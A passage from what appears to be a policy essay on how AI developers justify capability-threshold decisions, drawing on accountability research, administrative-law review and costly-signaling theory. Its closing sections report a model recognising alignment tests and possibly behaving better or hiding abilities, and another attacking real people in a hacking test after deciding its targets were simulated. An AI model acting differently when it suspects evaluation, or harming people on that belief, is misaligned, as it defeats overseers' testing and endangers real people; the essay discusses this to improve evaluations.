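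Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a regulator's legal powers, and the bank can't remove them. The six METR employees have desks and access to internal tools because Anthropic agreed to provide them.

Several changes would make it harder for a company to pick a friendly reviewer. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms for every audit, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and new ways to pay auditors. They also propose an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modeled on the US body that inspects public companies' auditors. Developers could, for instance, pay into a common fund and let the oversight body assign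 the auditors.

### What should follow from a bad review

A court can send a decision back or cancel it, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to respond to a critical review by answering the reviewer, revising the report, reconsidering its finding or delaying a model. The company may do any of these voluntarily.

The smallest useful change would be to require the company to reply publicly by a fixed date, perhaps 30 days after the review. If the reviewer found a gap in the reasoning, the company would have to fill it or explain why it didn't matter. This would take little effort, and it would stop a company from ignoring a serious objection.

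A reviewer's view that the company reached the wrong conclusion should trigger a stronger response. If the reviewer believes that nobody can rule out a crossing, the company could treat the threshold as crossed until it resolves the disagreement, unless the board decides otherwise and publishes its reasons. For a model already in use, this would mean adding safeguards or restricting access while the dispute continued. Management would need the board's agreement to dismiss the objection, though the reviewer could not block a model alone.

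There are serious arguments against giving reviewers this much influence. Nobody elected them, they can be wrong, and an overcautious reviewer could seriously harm a company and its customers. Companies might also respond by sharing less or by looking for lenient reviewers. As long as a bad review causes only some embarrassment, a company can risk inviting a tough critic. If a bad review could delay a product, the company would have a strong motive to invite someone else, so it would also have to give up control over who reviews it.

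## Whether duties to give reasons improve decisions, and what they cost

The case for written rationales and outside reviewers depends on people making better decisions when they know they will have to explain them. Nobody has tested this on AI threshold decisions. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments and studies of US agencies and courts. Some of this evidence is encouraging, but it also suggests that a badly designed duty could achieve nothing or even make decisions worse.

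### When expecting to explain a choice helps

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which some participants expected to justify their judgments to someone else. They found that this expectation encouraged careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Participants had to learn that they would be accountable before they formed an opinion, and they could not know what their audience wanted to hear. The audience also had to be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular answer. In a 2003 review, Lerner and Tetlock tried to predict when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it "makes matters even worse".

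A 1983 experiment by Tetlock shows that it matters when people learn they must give reasons. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case, and those who did not have to justify their judgment gave too much weight to what they read first. Participants who learned only after reading that they would have to justify their judgment did so just as much, while those who learned before reading avoided this mistake.

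In 1989 Tetlock and two colleagues asked students about political issues. Students who expected to explain themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted their stated views toward that person's, while those who did not know their listener's politics considered more sides of the question. Students who had already committed to a position spent their effort defending it. Staff who draft a system card often resemble these committed students. They usually know that management hopes to release the model, and they may already have told colleagues what they think of it.

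More effort does not always produce a better answer either. In another experiment, participants predicted students' grades from both useful and irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts swayed accountable participants more than the other participants, apparently because the accountable ones tried to use all the information they had. Tetlock and a colleague had people play regulators judging a drug that would help many patients but harm some. Those who had to justify their decision were more reluctant to let a new drug onto the market and more likely to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else. A government agency might respond to a duty to give reasons in the same way. At a company where release is the norm, a preference for the status quo could instead favor release.

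Most of these participants were students with little at stake. *Do the Right Thing* describes a more realistic test, in which professionals from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to the most accurate information, and could make them emphasize what the people they answered to would find acceptable.

Two findings support parts of the seven questions. Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that people put less money into a failing product when they expected others to judge how they had decided rather than how the product turned out. It also helped to set a minimum target in advance and plan to change course if results fell below it. A developer does much the same when it states beforehand which test result would change its mind. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the evidence for judging people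 on their process, but also notes blind spots in it. One obvious risk is that people who expect to be judged on their steps will complete them and stop thinking. Tetlock told Beck in an interview for *The Atlantic* that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" had good effects in his research.

### What changed after agencies lost in court

Agencies that lose in court have to explain their decisions again, so what they do next is some evidence of what a demand for reasons achieves. *To the Chevron Station* (Schuck and Elliott 1990) followed up cases that appeals courts had sent back to agencies. Challengers won major changes in the agency's position in about 40 percent of them. In the rest, the agency changed little or nothing, as the SEC did after Chenery. William Jordan later studied rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back as arbitrary between 1985 and 1995, and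 found that agencies still achieved their main goals in roughly four out of five cases.

These results are compatible, since an agency can make a large concession to a challenger and still keep most of its policy. They suggest that having to give better reasons changes a substantial minority of decisions without preventing the agency from acting. They do not show that the new decisions were better. People also tend to sue over weaker decisions, so a smaller share would probably change if decisions were challenged at random.

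Judges' own views affect which decisions agencies have to redo. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, examined appeals court rulings from 1996 to 2006 on whether decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board were arbitrary. They classified a decision as liberal or conservative mainly by who had challenged it, so an EPA rule challenged by a company counted as liberal. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents upheld liberal decisions more often than conservative ones, by roughly 15 percentage points, and Republican appointees favored conservative decisions by about the same margin. The pattern was stronger when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel.

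Miles and Sunstein had "grave doubts" that hard-look review was a neutral safeguard, though they did not conclude that politics dominated the votes. Strauss, replying in the same journal issue, defended the leading cases as a more reasonable framework than Miles and Sunstein had suggested. Sunstein has continued to see value in the doctrine, arguing in *Arbitrariness Review and Climate Change* (2022) that it reduces the risk of political considerations overriding scientific and economic judgments.

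People who review AI companies also have strong prior views, which can easily affect whether they judge a company's reasoning adequate. A reviewer who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may find gaps that a less worried colleague would not. In *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, Miles and Sunstein considered requiring panels with judges from both parties. A similar rule for AI would put people with different views of the danger on each review and let them write separate opinions when they disagree.

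### The ossification debate

The legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that courts had "ossified" rulemaking. Agencies feared that a judge would seize on any objection they left unanswered, so they spent years on studies and explanations and became reluctant to start new rules or revise old ones. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* likewise attributes most of the burdens that courts have placed on rulemaking to arbitrariness review.

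OSHA, for example, tried to update its limits on workplace chemicals by setting limits for 428 substances in a single rule. In 1992 an appeals court struck the rule down because OSHA had not explained the risk from each substance. Stephenson (2006) notes in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* that the court accepted that OSHA lacked the resources for 428 detailed analyses but required them anyway. Decades later, most of OSHA's limits still dated from around 1970.

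Scholars disagree about whether such rulings do any good. In 1991 another appeals court overturned the EPA's ban on most asbestos products, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome measures. Sunstein approved of the court's general approach because it stopped the EPA from relying on unjustified assumptions. McGarity thought the judges did not understand the subject and had "almost certainly got it wrong". The EPA did not ban the main type of asbestos still in use until 2024, after Congress rewrote the statute.

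Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's study of NHTSA, the car-safety regulator in State Farm, is the best-known case study of ossification. Congress had wanted the agency to make cars safer through general design standards, and NHTSA issued many in its first years. Then it lost some important cases. One court ruled that it had specified a crash-test dummy too loosely, and another that it had not shown that a new truck-brake standard would work reliably on the road. NHTSA increasingly turned to recalls, which courts rarely questioned but which Mashaw and Harfst thought did much less for safety. An angry Congress also contributed to this shift in 1974 by barring NHTSA from requiring cars that would not start until the driver fastened the seat belt.

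The regulator's shift to recalls suggests a risk for AI policy. An agency that had to explain formal findings in detail, but not private letters, would probably send more letters. A developer that had to give detailed reasons whenever it applied a threshold would have a motive to define fewer thresholds.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the thesis on much larger samples. In a 2010 study of rules from across the federal government between 1983 and 2006, they found little sign that procedural requirements generally slowed agencies down. In 2012 they looked at four decades of Interior Department rules, starting in 1950, well before hard-look review. They concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was mixed and relatively weak.

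Large samples also have a weakness, as the legal scholar Richard Pierce objected. Many Interior Department rules are routine, but a count gives each one as much weight as a ban on asbestos. A count also leaves out rules that agencies were deterred from proposing. Both sides may be right, since routine rules could pass quickly while a few important ones stall.

A threshold finding about a leading AI model would be controversial, but it would concern one product rather than 428 chemicals. Much of the burden McGarity described also comes from opponents who hire experts to attack every detail in court. A developer publishing its own reasons does not face such challenges, so the duty would burden it less, but the developer would probably be less careful than an agency that expects a lawsuit.

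### Explanations as a costly signal

Critics of hard-look review complain that judges cannot understand technical explanations and that agencies put too much effort into producing them. In Stephenson's theory, a court can learn something from that effort even if it cannot follow the science, because an agency will put a lot of work into an explanation only when it thinks the policy is worth it.

In his example, OSHA is considering a rule that would save between 0 and 20 lives a year, with every number in between equally likely. OSHA knows the true number but the court does not. OSHA thinks the rule is worthwhile if it saves at least 6 lives, while the court would want 12. Without any other information, the court would expect the rule to save 10 lives and reject it. But OSHA would not have adopted a rule that saved fewer than 6, so the court can raise its estimate to

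(6 + 20) / 2 = 13

and uphold the rule. OSHA has not needed to explain anything yet.

Now suppose the court wants at least 15 lives. OSHA's decision alone is no longer enough. The court therefore insists on a thorough explanation, and the staff time this takes is worth as much to OSHA as saving 5 lives. OSHA will now go ahead only if the rule saves at least 6 + 5 = 11 lives, and the court's estimate becomes

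(11 + 20) / 2 = 15.5.

The court can uphold the rule without understanding any of the explanation. A drawback of this method is that OSHA drops rules that would have saved between 6 and 11 lives. The method is also imprecise, because the court would uphold a rule that saves 12 lives even though it would have rejected that rule if it had known the number.

Stephenson makes two main assumptions. The first is that policies more valuable to the agency also tend to be more valuable to the court. The second is that the court can roughly judge the resources an agency put into an explanation from visible qualities such as thoroughness, detail and length.

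### Does the signal work for a developer?

Stephenson wrote about governments, and this paragraph extends his analysis to AI developers. His first assumption fails when a developer stands to profit from a "not crossed" finding. Suppose releasing a model would earn $500 million whether or not the model is dangerous, and a thorough rationale costs $5 million. The developer will pay for the rationale either way, so readers learn only that the release is worth more than $5 million to it. Developers might even be willing to spend more on justifying the release of more dangerous models, because the most capable models are likely to be both the most profitable and the most dangerous.

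The second assumption is also weakening, for agencies as well as companies. A language model can now produce hundreds of polished pages for very little money, so length and detail are much weaker evidence of effort. A ten-week laboratory trial is still expensive, but a developer with $500 million at stake would pay for one.

To be credible, a developer's signal that its model is safe would have to cost more if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. For example, the developer could promise to withdraw the model, at a cost of $400 million, if an independent trial later finds the dangerous ability. Suppose the trial would detect this ability in 60 percent of dangerous models and wrongly report it in 5 percent of safe ones. The promise would then cost the developer an average of $240 million if its model is dangerous and $20 million if it is safe. If regulators or customers offered advantages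 worth $100 million in return, only a developer that believed its model was safe would make the promise.

A binding statement of what would change the developer's conclusion seems more useful to readers than a long and impressive argument, but only if the developer has a fairly good idea which kind of model it has and someone can enforce the statement. Stephenson's original theoretical model fits a government restricting an AI model better than it fits a developer, provided that officials are trying to protect the public rather than punish a company.

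### Reasons written after the decision

Mashaw, Harfst and McGarity doubted that an agency's official explanation reveals much about how it really decided. Stephenson quotes the political scientist Martin Shapiro's complaint that agencies dress up their guesses in "costumes of technocratic rationality". AI companies have an extra temptation to do this, because they often plan a launch before they finish testing.

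In October 2026 this worry gained support from David Robinson, who had written such explanations at OpenAI before resigning after three and a half years. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

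Robinson argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's culture was broken and that new rules and laws would not be enough to fix it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He praised his former colleagues but thought the company could not take enough care while it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where planning is slow and layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

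OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was ensuring that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI had shelved the launch of its next Astra model that week after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

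That cancellation is evidence that test results can still stop a release at OpenAI. Robinson's account is one departing employee's opinion, and he did not accuse the company of falsifying its reports. But he knew the process from the inside, and his criticism fits the experiments on accountability. People who write under pressure for a launch everyone expects are unlikely to examine their own conclusions closely.

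The best reply to this objection is to have people write the reasons before the decision is made. Besides registering its cut-offs with an outsider before testing, a developer could have staff draft the case for each possible finding before management chooses one. Dated copies would let a reviewer check the order of events. A determined company could still decide informally beforehand, but it would have to keep up the pretense in front of many employees, any of whom might later leave and describe it publicly.

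### Boilerplate, attackers and lawyers

A developer that publishes many rationales will start to reuse its wording. Some reuse is helpful because a standard format makes models easier to compare. It is harmful when the wording would be equally true of any model, such as "our experts considered all the evidence." A legislature can discourage this by requiring content that has to change each time, including the result that counted most strongly against the finding and the developer's answer to it. Readers can also compare successive reports and ask why a paragraph stayed the same when the scores changed.

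Publication may also help attackers. An account of how testers got a model to break into a system would show others where to start, and thieves could learn from a "crossed" finding which model is worth stealing. As with government secrets, the developer can keep the testers' methods confidential and publish the rest. Thieves could still learn which models are most capable, but a serious thief could get that from the developer's advertising.

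The legal risk is harder to dismiss. A developer that writes "we think there is a 15 percent chance that this model has crossed the threshold" gives a future plaintiff strong evidence against it. In a study published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible people descriptions of accidents involving companies. They tended to punish a company more heavily if it had carefully weighed the costs and benefits of a safety measure before deciding against it. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to put such assessments in writing.

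Vague wording has risks of its own, because California can penalize misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a legislature that wants candor should also reduce the legal risk of being candid. US law bars plaintiffs in plane crash damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's official report as evidence, partly so that investigators can speak freely. A similar rule could keep a developer's honest estimates of uncertainty out of a damages trial, while still letting the court consider the test results and the developer's conduct. It should not protect a developer that lied. The rule would make it harder for some injured people to win, so it is worth adopting only if it makes the rationales more candid.

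### New models every few weeks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Claude Mythos 5.1, too soon for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues to finish in between. A duty to gather such evidence for each model would either delay every release or mean that the developer could explain a model's abilities only after replacing it.

However, developers can base most of the writing on earlier work. If a new model is close to the last one, the developer can explain what changed, repeat a few of the quicker tests and say why the earlier conclusion still holds. It can reserve the full rationale for a clear jump in ability. When evidence that takes longer to gather is not ready, the developer can apply stricter safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and relax them later if the trial turns out well.

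Approving each small step by comparing it with the one before is risky, because twenty modest improvements can add up to a large one. The developer should therefore sometimes compare the new model with the last one that had a full rationale. Companies also choose how often to release models, so if a company cannot explain one model before it launches the next, that may be a reason to slow down, as Robinson thought, rather than to drop the explanation.

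### Models that suspect a test

Better reasons cannot make up for bad evidence, and some of the evidence is getting worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or hide what it can do.

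Anthropic's own figure for the same model is lower because it measures something narrower. The company used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

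That omission matters a great deal. Imagine a model that would misbehave in 10 percent of real situations but never does so when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 96 percent of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.4 percent of them, and the chance that it gets through 100 scenarios without a single failure is

0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If it recognizes 43 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 5.7 percent of them, and the same chance falls to

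0.943¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003.

A clean result would provide almost no evidence in the first case and strong evidence in the second. Neither published figure is exactly the right input for this calculation, because a model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behavior.

In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real.

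If a model identified a task as a possible test, the developer should therefore trust a good result less, but it shouldn't dismiss a bad one. Before relying on good results for a "not crossed" finding, the developer should report how often the model identified tasks this way and compare its behavior on more and less realistic versions of the same task. If the finding depends on those results and the developer cannot estimate how this affected the model's behavior, it should say that it cannot rule out a crossing.
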